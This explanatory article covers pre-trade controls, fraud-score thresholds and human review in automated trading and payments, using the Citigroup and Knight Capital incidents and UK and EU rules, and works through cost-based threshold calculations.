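# Risk limits and human review in automated trading and fraud detection

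## How automated systems trade and block payments, and where a safeguard can step in

Automated trading uses computer programs to choose, place and manage orders in financial markets. Automated fraud detection uses programs to estimate whether a payment is honest and to stop it if it probably is not. Both work faster than people can check. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, or SEC (2010), noted when it wrote its market access rules that trading firms send orders in thousandths or even millionths of a second. *PixSim* (Zeimarani, Khatib and colleagues, 2026) reports that Pix, Brazil's instant-payment network, handles about 5.9 billion transfers a month, each final within seconds.

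Because people cannot check every action these programs take, firms use two kinds of safeguard. An automatic limit stops any action that breaks a preset condition. In human review, a person examines a case and can change the outcome. The reviewer can step in before the action takes effect, while it is still running, or afterwards, and the value of stepping in depends largely on how much harm can still be prevented or reversed at that point.

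### Rules, models and agents

People use the word "AI" for three different things in automated trading and fraud detection. The simplest is a fixed rule, a condition somebody wrote down. For example, Stripe, a large online payment processor, describes a rule in its *Fraud prevention rules* documentation that sends every prepaid card payment above 1,000 US dollars to review. Anyone can work out in advance what such a rule will do with a given payment.

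A machine-learning model is a formula that a computer has fitted to past cases, without a person writing its conditions. It may combine hundreds of details about a payment into a single number. An AI agent receives a goal, picks its own steps, acts through other software and uses the results to decide what to do next. An AI trading agent chooses and places trades itself through a brokerage or crypto account.

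Real systems mix the three. In its guidance, *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), the European Union's securities markets authority, ESMA, says some trading firms use neural networks or generative AI to produce a buy or sell signal, which a traditional algorithm then turns into orders, often with no human intervention. A design for payment decisions in *Trusted financial data for agentic commerce* (2026) uses several AI agents, but its last step uses two thresholds to sort payments into approve, review and decline.

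How to check a safeguard depends on whether it involves a rule, a model or an agent. A reviewer can often find a rule's gaps by reading it. A model needs to be tested on many cases and tested again after retraining, which ESMA lists among the changes after which a firm should consider new tests. An agent can act in too many possible sequences to list, so it makes sense to put hard limits outside it, on the account or connection through which it acts.

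### The life of an order

An order is an instruction to buy or sell something, usually with a quantity and often with a price. Either a person or a program may make the trading decision behind it. Under EU rules, trading counts as algorithmic if a program sets the order's timing, price, size or any other feature besides its destination. ESMA points out that this is true even if a trader approves each order before it is sent, because the program has still set the terms.

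One mistaken sale in London illustrates the rest of the route, because the regulator reconstructed it almost minute by minute. On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup meant to sell a basket of shares worth US$58 million. The *Final Notice* (2024), in which the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) fined the firm, describes how the trader typed the amount into the wrong field of the order management system, the program in which traders enter and follow their orders. The field was for the number of index units, so the system created a basket of 349 stocks worth US$444 billion, which implies a price of roughly US$7,650 per unit.

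At this point the order reached its first pre-trade controls, the automatic checks that an order must pass before it leaves the firm for the market. Some are hard blocks, which the trader cannot override, and others are soft blocks, warnings that stop the order until the trader overrides them. Citigroup's system put 711 messages of both kinds into a single pop-up window that showed only the first 18 lines, and the trader overrode all the soft blocks. Hard blocks removed US$248 billion from the order. A final window then displayed the remaining total, about US$196 billion, which gave the trader a second chance to intervene, but the trader clicked "OK".

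The basket then went to a trading algorithm. Selling a very large quantity at once drives the price down, so this type of algorithm splits each "parent" order (to sell a million shares of one company, for example) into many small "child" orders spread over the day. Citigroup's trader had chosen one designed to achieve the volume-weighted average price, which is the average price over the period, weighted by the number of shares traded at each price. Another program, the smart order router, sends each child order to an exchange, where it trades if there is a buyer.

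Controls at the algorithm's entrance blocked seven more orders, which left US$189 billion to sell. While the rest was running, other controls suspended 242 orders worth US$163 billion. People could have acted at this stage too. The desk that monitored such orders in real time had handed over to another desk because of staff leave, eight minutes before the trader sent the basket, and the second desk did not escalate the alerts. The trader cancelled the remaining orders after fourteen minutes, but exchanges had already executed US$1.4 billion of sales, which the cancellation could not reverse. A separate monitoring team emailed about the incident some twenty minutes after the cancellation. The FCA put Citigroup's loss at US$48 million.

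Two stronger safeguards can stop an order that is already running. A kill switch cancels a firm's unexecuted orders at once, and many versions also block new ones. A circuit breaker, run by the exchange, pauses trading when prices move too far too fast.

A firm's position is what it holds or owes after its orders execute. The position is "long" if the firm owns the shares and gains when they rise, and "short" if it has sold shares it does not own and must buy them later. Exposure also includes open orders. A firm that owns $3 million of a stock and has open orders to buy another $4 million has a position of $3 million and an exposure of $7 million. A capital threshold is a limit on the total exposure of a customer or the whole firm.

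The failure of Knight Capital, an American broker, on 1 August 2012 illustrates all of these terms. Knight's router was supposed to stop sending child orders once they had filled the parent. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a technician had failed to copy new code to one of eight servers, and the old code there no longer correctly counted the shares already traded. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the parent orders were complete, but this information never reached the router. The router sent millions of child orders for 212 small customer orders, trading more than 397 million shares in about 45 minutes.

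A size limit on single child orders would probably have done little here, because the problem was how many were sent. This is why ESMA expects firms to check the parent order, each child order and the running total of the child orders. Knight's position limits covered only some trading groups and ignored open orders, and the firm had no overall capital threshold that triggered an automatic stop. It accumulated about $3.5 billion in long positions across 80 stocks and $3.15 billion in short positions across 74 others. The net imbalance was only $350 million, although the unwanted positions totaled $6.65 billion. They cost Knight over $460 million.

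Senior staff saw positions piling up when the market opened. But their monitoring tool showed trades only after execution, lagged when volume was high, and did not display the limits, so staff had to memorize them. It also had no link to order entry, so they could not use it to stop the runaway router. The SEC reasonably treated this as a failure of control.

### The life of a payment

When a shopper submits a card payment, a model computes a fraud score, an estimate of how likely the payment is to be fraudulent. Banks score whole accounts in a similar way. Stripe's *Transaction risk prevention* describes a scale from 0 to 99, where by default 65 or above means elevated risk and 75 or above means high risk.

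The score does nothing by itself. Somebody has to choose a decision threshold, the score above which the system acts, and most institutions need at least two. Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, writes the arrangement as follows, with *S* for the score, *L* for the lower threshold and *H* for the upper one:

- approve if *S* ≤ *L*
- review if *L* < *S* < *H*
- block if *S* ≥ *H*

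Working systems have a few more outcomes than these. The merchant or bank can ask for more proof of identity instead of refusing a payment. For online card purchases, this usually means 3D Secure, in which the bank that issued the card asks the buyer to confirm the purchase, such as with a code or in the bank's app. A hold temporarily stops one payment or sum, while a decline refuses the payment. A freeze stops the use of a whole account, and closing the account ends the customer relationship.

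Suspicion about a single transfer can lead to a freeze. Zeimarani and colleagues explain that in Brazil, a bank that marks its own customer as involved in a fraud must reject all of that customer's incoming and outgoing Pix payments, except returns of money. Since September 2026, the customer can contest the mark and must get a decision within seven days, which is a long time to go without the usual means of payment.

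An alert is a case that a model or rule has flagged for attention. Some alerts go to a human analyst, but the number is limited by review capacity, which is how many cases the reviewers can examine properly in a given time. *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (Leitão, Saleiro and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a merchant's fraud team that sees only the hardest purchases, perhaps 5% of the total, while the model handles the rest. Researchers have tried to train systems to decide which cases to keep and who should review the others, a technique known as learning to defer.

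A reviewer's options depend on when the review happens. In Stripe's example of a card payment with a score of 68, the card network has already approved the payment by the time it enters the review queue, so the remedy is a refund. On Pix, the paying bank can hold a suspicious transfer so that an analyst can review it before any money moves, but only for 30 minutes by day or 60 at night.

The FCA's *Guidance for firms that enables a risk-based approach to payments* (2024) allows British banks to delay an outgoing transfer by up to four business days while they contact the payer or others such as the police. The banks need reasonable grounds to suspect fraud by someone other than the payer. An unusual payment justifies an initial inquiry but is not in itself a ground for suspicion.

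An assessment of such a system should also cover what happens to a payment when neither a reviewer nor the model makes a decision. In the Pix rules as Zeimarani and colleagues model them, a transfer settles by default when its hold runs out. In an example record in Stripe's documentation, a payment is authorised even though an error prevented the model from scoring it. Both defaults favour honest customers, but they can also let a thief's payment through when the review queue is long or the model is down.

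Fraud that got through comes to light slowly, through investigations, disputes and chargebacks, in which a cardholder's bank takes the money back from the merchant. A declined purchase usually produces no such evidence, because a purchase that never happened cannot turn out to be fraudulent. As a result, a fraud team learns much more about the frauds it missed than about the honest customers it turned away. Leitão and colleagues discuss this gap in the data, which is usually called selective labels.

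### Two kinds of error, and how long each one lasts

A false positive is a legitimate order or payment treated as bad. Suppose a pension fund wants to sell $30 million of shares after bad news, but its broker blocks any single order above $25 million. The price drops 2% while someone finds a manager to approve the sale, and the fund receives $600,000 less for its shares. Similarly, a fraud detection model might decline a traveller's card at a hotel desk abroad because it has no record of her spending money in that country.

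A false negative is a bad order or a fraud that the system lets through. For example, a trader types 100,000 shares instead of 10,000, and the larger figure is still under the limit. Or a thief uses a stolen card to buy a laptop at a shop where the card's owner often buys things, and the score is 40.

Percentages for these errors need some care. Deng measures the error of each automatic action among the cases that received it, so the error of blocking is the share of blocked payments that were honest. Take 10,000 payments, of which the system blocks 50, and let 20 of those be honest. By this measure 40% of the blocks are wrong, although the system has stopped only about 0.2% of honest payments. A bank could truthfully quote either figure. (What each error costs is a separate calculation.)

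Automated trading and fraud detection differ most in how fast the damage grows and whether anyone can undo it. For trading, the SEC gave the example of a faulty program that sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If the firm takes two minutes to notice, the program has sent 120,000 orders worth $720 million. Exchanges cancel some erroneous trades, but a firm cannot count on that, and otherwise it has to close the resulting position at whatever price the market offers. A reviewer who takes even two minutes per case is too slow to be the main defence, so automatic limits have to stop the first bad orders. People are most useful earlier, when they set those limits.

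A wrongly blocked payment is generally easier to repair, because someone can lift the block. But the customer bears the harm in the meantime, and lifting the block may not restore what was lost. If a merchant adds a wrongly blocked customer to Stripe's allow list, that prevents future blocks, but Stripe does not retry the failed payment. British banks that delay a transfer must cover the interest and charges the payer incurs as a direct result. The FCA confirms that this duty does not cover wider losses, such as an investment the customer could not make in time.

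A wrongful block leaves room for repair, but a fraud that gets through on an instant network can be about as final as an executed trade. Victims got back about 9% of the disputed Pix money that banks accepted as eligible for return in 2025, mostly because the receiving accounts were already empty or nearly so. In one case that Zeimarani and colleagues take from Brazilian central bank training material, the first accounts to receive the stolen money passed it on within two to four minutes, and R$863,000 went through four layers of accounts in under five hours. If a review starts after settlement on such a network, there will usually be little left to recover, so a bank that wants a person to judge a transfer has to hold it first.

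## Working out what each kind of error costs

To choose a decision threshold, a bank needs to know how much it costs to let a fraud through and how much it costs to turn away an honest customer. The calculation is easiest when the system can only pass or block a payment, so the reasoning starts with that case before adding a third action, sending some payments to a person.

### A threshold from two costs

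Let *p* be the probability that a payment is fraudulent, *L* the loss if a fraud passes, and *c* the cost of blocking an honest payment. Passing the payment then costs *pL* on average, and blocking it costs (1 − *p*)*c*. Blocking is cheaper when

*pL* > (1 − *p*)*c*

Collecting the terms with *p* on one side gives *p*(*c* + *L*) > *c*, so the system should block when

*p* > *c* / (*c* + *L*)

Suppose a missed fraud costs £500 and a wrongful block costs £20, for a call to the help desk and a lost fee. Blocking a payment then saves money on average if the probability of fraud is above 20/520, or 3.8%. A payment at this threshold is 96% likely to be honest, but the threshold is this low because 25 wrongful blocks cost the same as one missed fraud.

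If we also count the customer's own harm, such as a missed flight or a late-payment charge, and set *c* at £200, the threshold rises to 200/700, or 28.6%. Passing a payment with a 10% chance of being fraudulent costs £50 on average. Blocking it costs an average of £18 on the first estimate of *c* and £180 on the second. Two banks with the same model and customers could therefore make opposite decisions about this payment purely because they disagree about what a wrongful block costs.

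If both errors cost the same, the threshold is 50%. Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, start from that case but point out that in practice the two costs differ and can vary from one case to the next. For payments they vary a lot. UK Finance, the trade body for British banks, reports in its *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) that the average card fraud in 2025 cost £158. The report's totals for authorised fraud, in which a criminal tricks the account holder into sending the money, work out at about £2,320 a case. With *c* at £20, the threshold would be 11% for the card payment and 0.9% for the transfer. A bank that uses one threshold for all payments is therefore almost certainly setting it wrong for some of them. The real gap is probably narrower than these figures suggest, because *c* also tends to rise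 with the amount, since blocking a house deposit does more harm than blocking a payment for lunch.

### Scores have to be true probabilities

The rule compares *p* with a ratio of two sums of money, so *p* has to be a real probability. A score is "calibrated" if, among payments scored at 10%, about 10% turn out to be fraudulent. Many useful scores are not calibrated. A model can rank payments well from least to most suspicious and still give a score of 40% to a group in which only 2% are fraudulent. A team could find a workable cut-off for such a score by trial and error, but it could not use *c*/(*c* + *L*) as the cut-off.

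One way to get calibrated scores is to train the model with the logistic loss, as Alves and colleagues do. If the model gives a payment a probability *p* of being fraudulent, the penalty is −log(*p*) when the payment turns out fraudulent and −log(1 − *p*) when it turns out honest. In a group of payments of which 10% are fraudulent, the average penalty is 0.33 if the model scores every payment at 10%, 0.44 if it scores them at 30%, and 0.38 if it scores them at 3%. The true frequency always gives the lowest average penalty, so with enough data and a flexible enough model, training pushes the scores towards it.

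Because fraud is so rare, teams commonly train a model on a sample that keeps every fraud but only a fraction of the honest payments. If they keep one honest payment in a hundred, the model's odds of fraud will be a hundred times too high. A payment with a true 1% chance of fraud has odds of 1 to 99, but in this sample the odds become 100 to 99, and the model's estimate is about 50%. The bank would then block the payment under either threshold worked out above, though it should pass under both. To correct this, the team has to remember to divide the odds by a hundred before applying the rule.

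Calibration also degrades over time. Leitão and colleagues note that fraudsters change their strategies in response to detection systems, so a score that meant a 10% chance of fraud last year may mean a 20% chance this year. Because of selective labels, a bank also has the least evidence about the scores that lead to a block.

### Why most flags are wrong when fraud is rare

In a made-up example, 1,000 of 1,000,000 payments are fraudulent. A model catches 80% of the frauds and wrongly flags 0.5% of the 999,000 honest payments. It therefore flags 800 frauds and 4,995 honest payments, so only about 14% of its 5,795 flags are right. Most of the flags are wrong, despite the low error rate on honest payments, because there are 999 times as many honest payments as frauds.

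Whether a system is worth having when six flags in seven are wrong depends on the cost of each kind of error. With *L* at £500, blocking every flagged payment prevents £400,000 of fraud. If each wrongful block costs £20, the total is about £100,000, and the bank comes out well ahead. If each costs £200, the total is £999,000, and the bank would be better off without the model.

An average can also mislead. Suppose the 2,000 highest-scoring flags contain 740 of the frauds and the other 3,795 flags contain 60. Blocking the second group prevents £30,000 of fraud but, even at £20 each, the wrongful blocks cost £74,700. The system still saves money overall, although this group, about two thirds of its blocks, loses money. A good overall hit rate therefore does not show that the threshold is in the right place. The threshold should depend on the probability of fraud in the lowest-scoring payment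 it blocks.

Real fraud is rarer than in the example. The *2025 Report on Payment Fraud*, by the European Banking Authority and the European Central Bank, found that about 0.015% of card payments in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) were fraudulent by number in 2024. The rate for credit transfers, the ordinary payments from one bank account to another, was 0.002% to 0.003%. The table shows the results of applying the same imaginary model to a million payments at each rate.

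| Share of payments that are fraudulent | Frauds caught | Honest payments flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (the example) | 800 | 4,995 | 14% |
| 0.015% (cards) | 120 | 4,999 | 2.3% |
| 0.0025% (credit transfers) | 20 | 5,000 | 0.4% |

To get back to 14% on cards, the model would have to flag about one honest payment in 1,300 instead of one in 200.

The true figures are somewhat better than the lower rows suggest, because a model also screens the fraud attempts that banks stop. According to UK Finance, banks stop 70p in every £1 of attempted unauthorised fraud, in which a third party makes a payment without the account holder's permission. That share is measured by value, not by number of cases, but even if the rate of attempted card fraud were three times the rate of completed fraud, more than nine in ten flags would be wrong.

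### Who pays for which error

So far, *c* and *L* have represented the full cost of each error, no matter who bears it. A bank will tend to count only the part that shows up in its own accounts.

Suppose a bank bears the entire £500 loss from each fraud because it refunds customers in full. A wrongful block does £200 of harm, but £180 of that falls on the customer. The bank sets its threshold at 3.8% based on its own costs, when counting everyone's costs would put it at 28.6%. It therefore blocks every payment between those two thresholds, although on average those blocks do more harm than good.

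Now suppose the bank refunds nothing, and a fraud costs it only £25 in complaint handling. Its threshold becomes 20/45, or 44%, and it blocks too little. A bank that bore a tenth of each cost would again have a threshold of 28.6%, so the distortion comes from bearing a bigger share of one cost than of the other.

UK Finance counted £1.28 billion stolen through fraud in the UK in 2025, up 4%, across 4.06 million cases. Fraudsters stole another £659.5 million in the first half of 2026, up 8% on a year earlier, according to The Paypers' *UK Finance*, a trade-press summary of the banks' half-year figures. The EBA and ECB put fraud across the European Economic Area at €4.2 billion in 2024, up 17%.

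| Fraud | Amount | Who ended up paying | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK, unauthorised, 2025 | £703.4 million | Banks refund almost all card cases | UK Finance |
| UK, authorised, first half of 2026 | £316 million | Victims got 65% back | The Paypers |
| European Economic Area, cards, 2024 | €1.3 billion | Users bore 38% of losses | EBA and ECB |
| European Economic Area, credit transfers, 2024 | €2.5 billion | Users bore about 85% of losses | EBA and ECB |

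A European bank that bears 15% of a €500 transfer fraud (€75) and €20 of each wrongful block would block transfers when the probability of fraud exceeds 20/95, or 21%. If a wrongful block does no harm beyond the bank's €20, the right threshold is 3.8% and the bank lets far too much fraud through. If the full harm is €200, the right threshold is 28.6% and the bank blocks too much. Judging the bank's threshold therefore requires knowing the full harm of a wrongful block as well as who pays for fraud.

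The Payment Systems Regulator (2026), which oversees the UK's payment networks, reports that victims got back 88% of the money, or £316 million, in the eighteen months to March 2026. That figure covers only claims within its reimbursement rules, about 301,500 of roughly 438,000. The rules exclude international payments and payments to crypto exchanges, for example. A bank estimating its own *L* needs the rate for its own mix of payments.

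### What happened when British banks had to refund scams

The reimbursement rules are the closest thing to a test of this reasoning. Since October 2024, British payment firms have had to refund eligible victims of authorised fraud up to £85,000 a claim, with the sending and receiving firms each paying half. Before that, many large banks refunded victims under a voluntary code, while most other firms refunded little. If the reasoning is right, firms whose share of *L* rose should block more payments, both fraudulent and honest.

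The first half of the prediction seems to have come true, at least for a while. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the regulator commissioned, found that the value of scams sent over Faster Payments, the UK's instant-payment system, was about 21%, or £73 million a year, lower after the rules began than in 2023. The falls were largest at firms that had previously had the highest fraud rates. One firm outside the voluntary code said that its chief executive led a review, that it then introduced new models and a way to hold risky payments, and that its losses were around 50% below forecast.

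The evidence for cause and effect is only suggestive, because the rules took effect for every firm at once and left no comparison group. UK Finance objected that the evaluation under-reports scams that victims discover late, and UK Finance's own figures show losses from authorised fraud rising 19% in 2025. Much of that conflict arises because UK Finance counts a scam when the bank closes the claim, while Frontier Economics counted it when the money moved, and included only scams that victims reported within six months.

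Late discovery is a good explanation for investment fraud, which can take a year or more to surface. It works less well for purchase scams, because buyers notice when goods never arrive, and The Paypers reports that purchase scam losses rose 24% in the first half of 2026. Frontier Economics itself found that the number of scam payments rose again in the spring and summer of 2025, mostly in small amounts. The early drop looks real, but it may not have lasted.

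The rules for sharing losses can also leave the victim with all of a small loss or part of a very large one. A firm may deduct up to £100 from each refund, so a £90 scam can cost it nothing except the paperwork. The firm's compulsory share stops growing at £85,000, even if the victim lost more. Under 1% of qualifying claims are that large, but they are the ones in which a person might lose a house deposit.

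### The missing count of wrongful blocks

The second half of the prediction is that honest customers would have more payments blocked. Before the change, industry respondents warned that greater liability could mean more delayed and rejected payments, according to consultation responses published by the Payment Systems Regulator (2023). Afterwards, one firm told Frontier Economics that it had "frozen more payments than we've ever frozen before". Another said it had held more payments at first, but that fewer genuine ones were now triggering its controls.

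The firms gave the evaluators no comparable figures on false positives, the share of payments held or legitimate payments delayed, so Frontier Economics concluded that friction had increased but could not estimate by how much. The ombudsman reported relatively few complaints about delays. This is mildly reassuring, but a customer whose blocked transfer is released after a few hours has little reason to file a formal complaint.

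The interviews give some idea of how unequal the harm is. One firm worried about business customers, whose staff may go unpaid if a payment is stopped. A consumer group described a woman whose account was frozen when she could barely leave home and relied on online banking. For someone with a second bank card, *c* might be a few pounds, but for these customers it could easily exceed the £200 in the example.

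Frontier Economics estimated the policy's net benefit at £17 million to £29 million a year, by subtracting £44 million to £56 million in extra costs for firms from the £73 million fall in fraud. Those costs leave out wrongful blocks. If each one cost £200, 85,000 extra wrongful blocks a year would cancel the lower estimate. That is fewer than three for each scam in the annual fall of 34,800, and the base-rate example had six wrong flags for every right one. If each one cost £20, it would take 850,000. The estimate also leaves out the benefit of sparing people distress, and 85% of scam victims in a survey for the regulator reported long-term effects. The policy may well have been worth it, but the published figures are not enough to tell.

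Companies that sell fraud-detection software offer estimates of how many payments are wrongly declined. They have an interest in a large number and, like everyone else, struggle to find out which declined payments were honest. Their estimates are a poor substitute for a bank's own count of the blocks it later reversed, which at least sets a minimum for the number of wrong declines.

### The same calculation for a trading system

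In trading, *L* is not a fixed amount, because the loss grows until something stops the program. A rough estimate is:

loss ≈ (exposure built per second × seconds until stopped × adverse price move) + cost of unwinding

The faulty program in the SEC's example builds $6 million of exposure every second, so after two minutes the firm holds $720 million of unwanted shares. If the price falls 1% before the firm can sell, and selling in a hurry costs another 0.5%, the firm loses $7.2 million plus $3.6 million, or $10.8 million in total. With the same percentages, stopping the program after five seconds would leave a $30 million position and a $450,000 loss.

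Those percentages are guesses, and for a long runaway they are probably too low. The program's own buying pushes the price up, and the price drops back when the firm sells. A larger position also takes longer to sell or needs a bigger discount. If the percentage loss doubles whenever the position doubles, a runaway that lasts twice as long loses four times as much. Citigroup's mistaken sales in 2022 cost it about 3.4% of their value, and Knight Capital lost about 7% of the value of its unwanted positions. At 7%, the two-minute example would cost $50 million.

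A needless stop also costs money. The firm misses the trades it would have made, and that loss is fairly easy to estimate from its usual profits. An unhedged position is often the bigger danger. To hedge is to take a second position that gains when the first one loses. For example, a firm might buy $40 million of shares from a customer and immediately sell index futures (contracts whose value follows the market) to offset the risk. If a kill switch cancels the futures sale, the firm owns $40 million of shares with no protection, and a 0.3% fall during a ten-minute stop would cost it $120,000. The average cost is lower because prices could just as well rise, but firms hedge to avoid that uncertainty.

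Here too, part of the cost can fall on someone else. When a broker wrongly refuses a customer's order, the broker loses a commission and the customer may miss the price, as the pension fund did in the earlier example. Turbulent markets produce bursts of unusual but legitimate orders, which set off false alarms. *c* is also likely to be highest in these markets, because an unhedged position can lose the most then, so an estimate of *c* from a quiet day will be too low.

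The payment threshold also works for deciding whether to stop a trading program, if *L* is the extra loss from waiting. Suppose staff need one minute to find out whether a strange burst of orders is a malfunction, and a needless stop costs $130,000 (the $120,000 above plus $10,000 in missed trades). If a faulty program builds positions at $6 million a second and loses the original 1.5% on them, waiting a minute costs $5.4 million. The threshold is then 130,000/5,530,000, or about 2.4%, so the firm should stop the program on a slight suspicion and investigate afterwards. If the program builds positions at only $10,000 a second, waiting a minute costs $9,000 and the threshold is 94%, so staff should investigate before stopping it.

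## Setting limits that an order must pass before it reaches the market

A firm can stop a bad order most cheaply before it reaches an exchange. A pre-trade control compares one feature of the order, such as its price or size, with a preset limit and blocks the order if it falls outside that limit. Choosing the limit is hard because one low enough to catch most mistakes will also block some orders that customers want. Firms also need several controls, since an order can pass one check and still be disastrous in another respect.

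### What each control catches and misses

A price collar blocks an order whose price is too far from a reference price, such as the last trade. If a stock trades at $50 and the collar is 5%, an order to buy at $500 is blocked. A collar limits only price, so an order for ten times too many shares passes if its price is right. If a runaway program pushes the price up 1% at a time and the reference price follows, each order stays within the 5% limit and also passes. A second collar that covers a longer period can stop this. But when a takeover bid lifts a stock by 30%, a collar around yesterday's price blocks every sensible order until the reference price catches up.

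A maximum order value caps the money in one order, and a maximum order volume caps the number of shares. Firms need both. An order for five million shares at 10 cents is worth only $500,000, which many value limits would allow, but it could equal several weeks' trading in a small company's stock. A value limit also depends on a working price feed, which a volume limit doesn't need. Neither limit stops a mistake spread over many orders of ordinary size, so a basket of several hundred stocks needs a separate limit on its total.

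A message limit caps how many instructions a firm sends to an exchange in a given time, including changes and cancellations. It can stop a program that is stuck in a loop, even if the loop never produces a trade, but it won't catch a single enormous order. False alarms are most likely in turbulent markets, when firms that continuously offer to buy and sell have to revise their prices often. Because cancellations count as messages, a badly designed limit could stop a firm from withdrawing orders it is worried about. Reserving part of the allowance for cancellations is safer.

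A throttle on repeated execution counts how many times a trading strategy has run and switches it off after a preset number of runs. A designated employee must then switch it back on. The throttle suits faults like the one in Knight Capital's router, which kept sending child orders for parent orders that were already complete. The firm still bears any losses from the runs before the cutoff. Fifty repetitions of a $10,000 order are usually harmless, but fifty of a $5 million order add up to $250 million.

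A duplicate check rejects an order that matches a recent one in stock, direction, size and price. This check is hard to set because an algorithm working through a large order may legitimately send 500 shares at the same price repeatedly, while a faulty program that varies the size by one share passes the check.

Citigroup accidentally disabled its check for duplicate orders, according to the *Final Notice* (2024) it received from the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises the soundness of banks. In January 2021, staff asked to remove some checks in the order router that another system already performed. Because of a software bug, this also disabled the router's duplicate check on child orders, along with a volume check and a price check. In May, a client's order set off about 600 child orders a second, and the router generated 1,066,493 of them before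 an IT team cancelled the parent order. The exchange noticed the problem before Citigroup's monitoring staff, who had received no alert because the duplicate check that should have produced it was disabled. A control that never triggers may be well set or switched off, and sending a test order that it should refuse is an easy way to find out.

Capital thresholds are the best protection against a mistake made up of many normal-looking orders, provided they count open orders as well as positions. Suppose a customer with a $10 million threshold owns $3 million of shares and has open orders to buy another $4 million. A new $4 million order would bring the exposure to $11 million, so the broker should refuse it. A system that counted only positions would put the total at $7 million and accept the order, and it would keep accepting more until the exchange reported some trades. The total should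 also add the sizes of long and short positions instead of subtracting one from the other, since Knight's long and short positions largely offset each other.

If open orders count toward a limit, a firm may need a much higher limit to do its normal business, and a higher limit allows a bigger loss. For example, a firm might have $50 million of offers in the market and expect only $2 million of them to trade.

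### What the American and European rules require

In the United States, the main requirement is Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, which brokers have had to follow since July 2011. Some brokers had previously let customers send orders straight to an exchange under the broker's identity with no checks at all, a practice known as naked access. The rule ended this. According to the SEC, a broker with market access must have controls that:

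- prevent orders that exceed preset credit or capital thresholds, or that appear to be erroneous
- prevent orders in securities that the broker or customer may not trade
- restrict access to trading systems to authorised people
- give surveillance staff immediate reports of executed trades.

The broker must keep these controls under its direct and exclusive control, with a narrow exception for customers that are registered brokers. It must review their effectiveness at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify each year that the controls comply.

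The European standard is more specific about the tools. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), usually called RTS 6, also remains part of UK law. Article 15 requires firms that trade by algorithm to have price collars, maximum order values, maximum order volumes, message limits and throttles on repeated execution. Firms must count every order toward these limits as soon as they send it. They must also set market and credit risk limits that reflect their capital, strategy and experience, and block traders from instruments they have no permission to trade. The list does not include duplicate checks, though a throttle or message limit can catch some of the same faults.

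Limits can stop good orders, so Article 15 also lets a firm submit a blocked order, but only for a specific trade, temporarily and in exceptional circumstances. The risk management function must verify the order and a designated person must authorise it.

Both rules let firms choose their own limits, so a firm can have every listed control and still set the limits too high to have any effect. This seems to be a current problem in the US. FindKnowDo's *FINRA Highlights Compliance Focus for 2026* summarises the *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) from FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulator. The findings it lists include firms that set unreasonable capital and credit thresholds and did not document their justification for them.

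Pending amendments look minor for order limits. The SEC has proposed to rescind Rule 611, which protects the best prices displayed on other exchanges, and Morrison Foerster's *SEC Proposes Landmark Rollback of Core Regulation* (2026) reports that the proposal includes conforming changes to Rule 15c3-5. The original Rule 15c3-5 exempts some brokers from most of its requirements when they route orders to satisfy Rule 611, so that exemption would need rewriting. In Britain, the FCA is consulting on removing short-selling flags from the records that RTS 6 requires, according to National Law Review's *FCA Consults on Guidance and Transitional Provisions*, which would change record-keeping but not order limits.

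### Hard blocks, soft blocks and AI signals

ESMA's briefing of February 2026 gives the most detailed official account of how to apply Article 15. It followed a 2024 review of pre-trade controls across the EU. Regulators began that review because a mistaken sale by Citigroup had set off a "flash crash" in Nordic markets in 2022. The briefing is not binding, but national regulators are likely to use it when they inspect firms.

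ESMA treats hard blocks as mandatory and strongly recommends soft blocks. Even with somebody else's consent, traders should not be able to override a hard block without a thorough review of the limit. They also should not be able to get round it by splitting a blocked order into smaller ones. The trading, risk management and compliance functions should set hard limits together, and any change should involve risk management and compliance.

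A limit is not a hard block if traders can change it themselves. Between January 2020 and February 2021, Citigroup's equity derivatives traders changed the maximum value in an automated quoting system about 985 times without the approval that the firm's policy required, according to the PRA. They raised the limit on 31 of those occasions. The FCA reviewed ten trading firms in 2025 and found that all had adequate pre-trade controls but some had not defined who owned them, according to Mondaq's *FCA Findings Following UK Review Of Algorithmic Trading Controls*.

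A soft block should trigger at a lower level than the hard block and alert monitoring staff as well as the trader. ESMA recommends requiring active input to override it, such as re-entering the order's details. Several soft blocks in quick succession should prompt monitoring staff to look for unusual trading.

ESMA expects firms to document how they calibrate their controls and to support the method with data. Relevant factors include the type of trading, the instrument's price, liquidity and volatility, and how much risk the firm is willing to take. Firms should test controls before using them and again after an incident or a major change in the market. They should also count how often each control triggers. The count alone doesn't show whether a control stopped 50 mistakes or refused 50 good orders, so someone also has to record whether each blocked order was a mistake.

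The guidance on AI mostly extends these duties. Firms should consider the full range of signals that might drive their algorithms, and whether the technology behind a signal is deterministic, meaning the same input always gives the same output. ESMA also warns that many small recalibrations can add up to a material change that nobody has tested. Compliance staff need a general understanding of how the algorithms work, so the firm has to be able to explain how AI affects the algorithms' decisions. The EU's AI Act does not currently class AI-based algorithmic trading as high-risk, but the list of high-risk uses is reviewed every year.

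Past behaviour is a weaker guide to the right limit for an AI signal. A model that never produced an order for more than 20,000 shares in testing might produce one for 2 million after retraining, or when it receives unfamiliar data. The firm can use the model's normal orders to set a soft block, but it should base the hard block on the loss it could bear if the signal were completely wrong.

### Working out a limit from trading volume and past orders

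A sensible limit on order size depends on the stock's average daily volume, which is the number of shares traded on a typical day, and on the desk's normal order size. An order that is large relative to the daily volume will move the price, and an order far above the desk's normal size is more likely to be a mistake.

In this made-up example, a desk sends 10,000 orders a year in a stock that trades 2 million shares a day at $50. Its median order is 10,000 shares. To estimate how many good orders a proposed limit would refuse, the desk can count its past orders above that limit. To estimate how many bad orders the limit would stop, it can multiply every past order by ten, as if the trader had typed an extra zero, and count how many results exceed the limit. It then does the same with a factor of a hundred.

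| Hard limit (shares) | Share of average daily volume | Good orders refused a year | Tenfold errors stopped | Hundredfold errors stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
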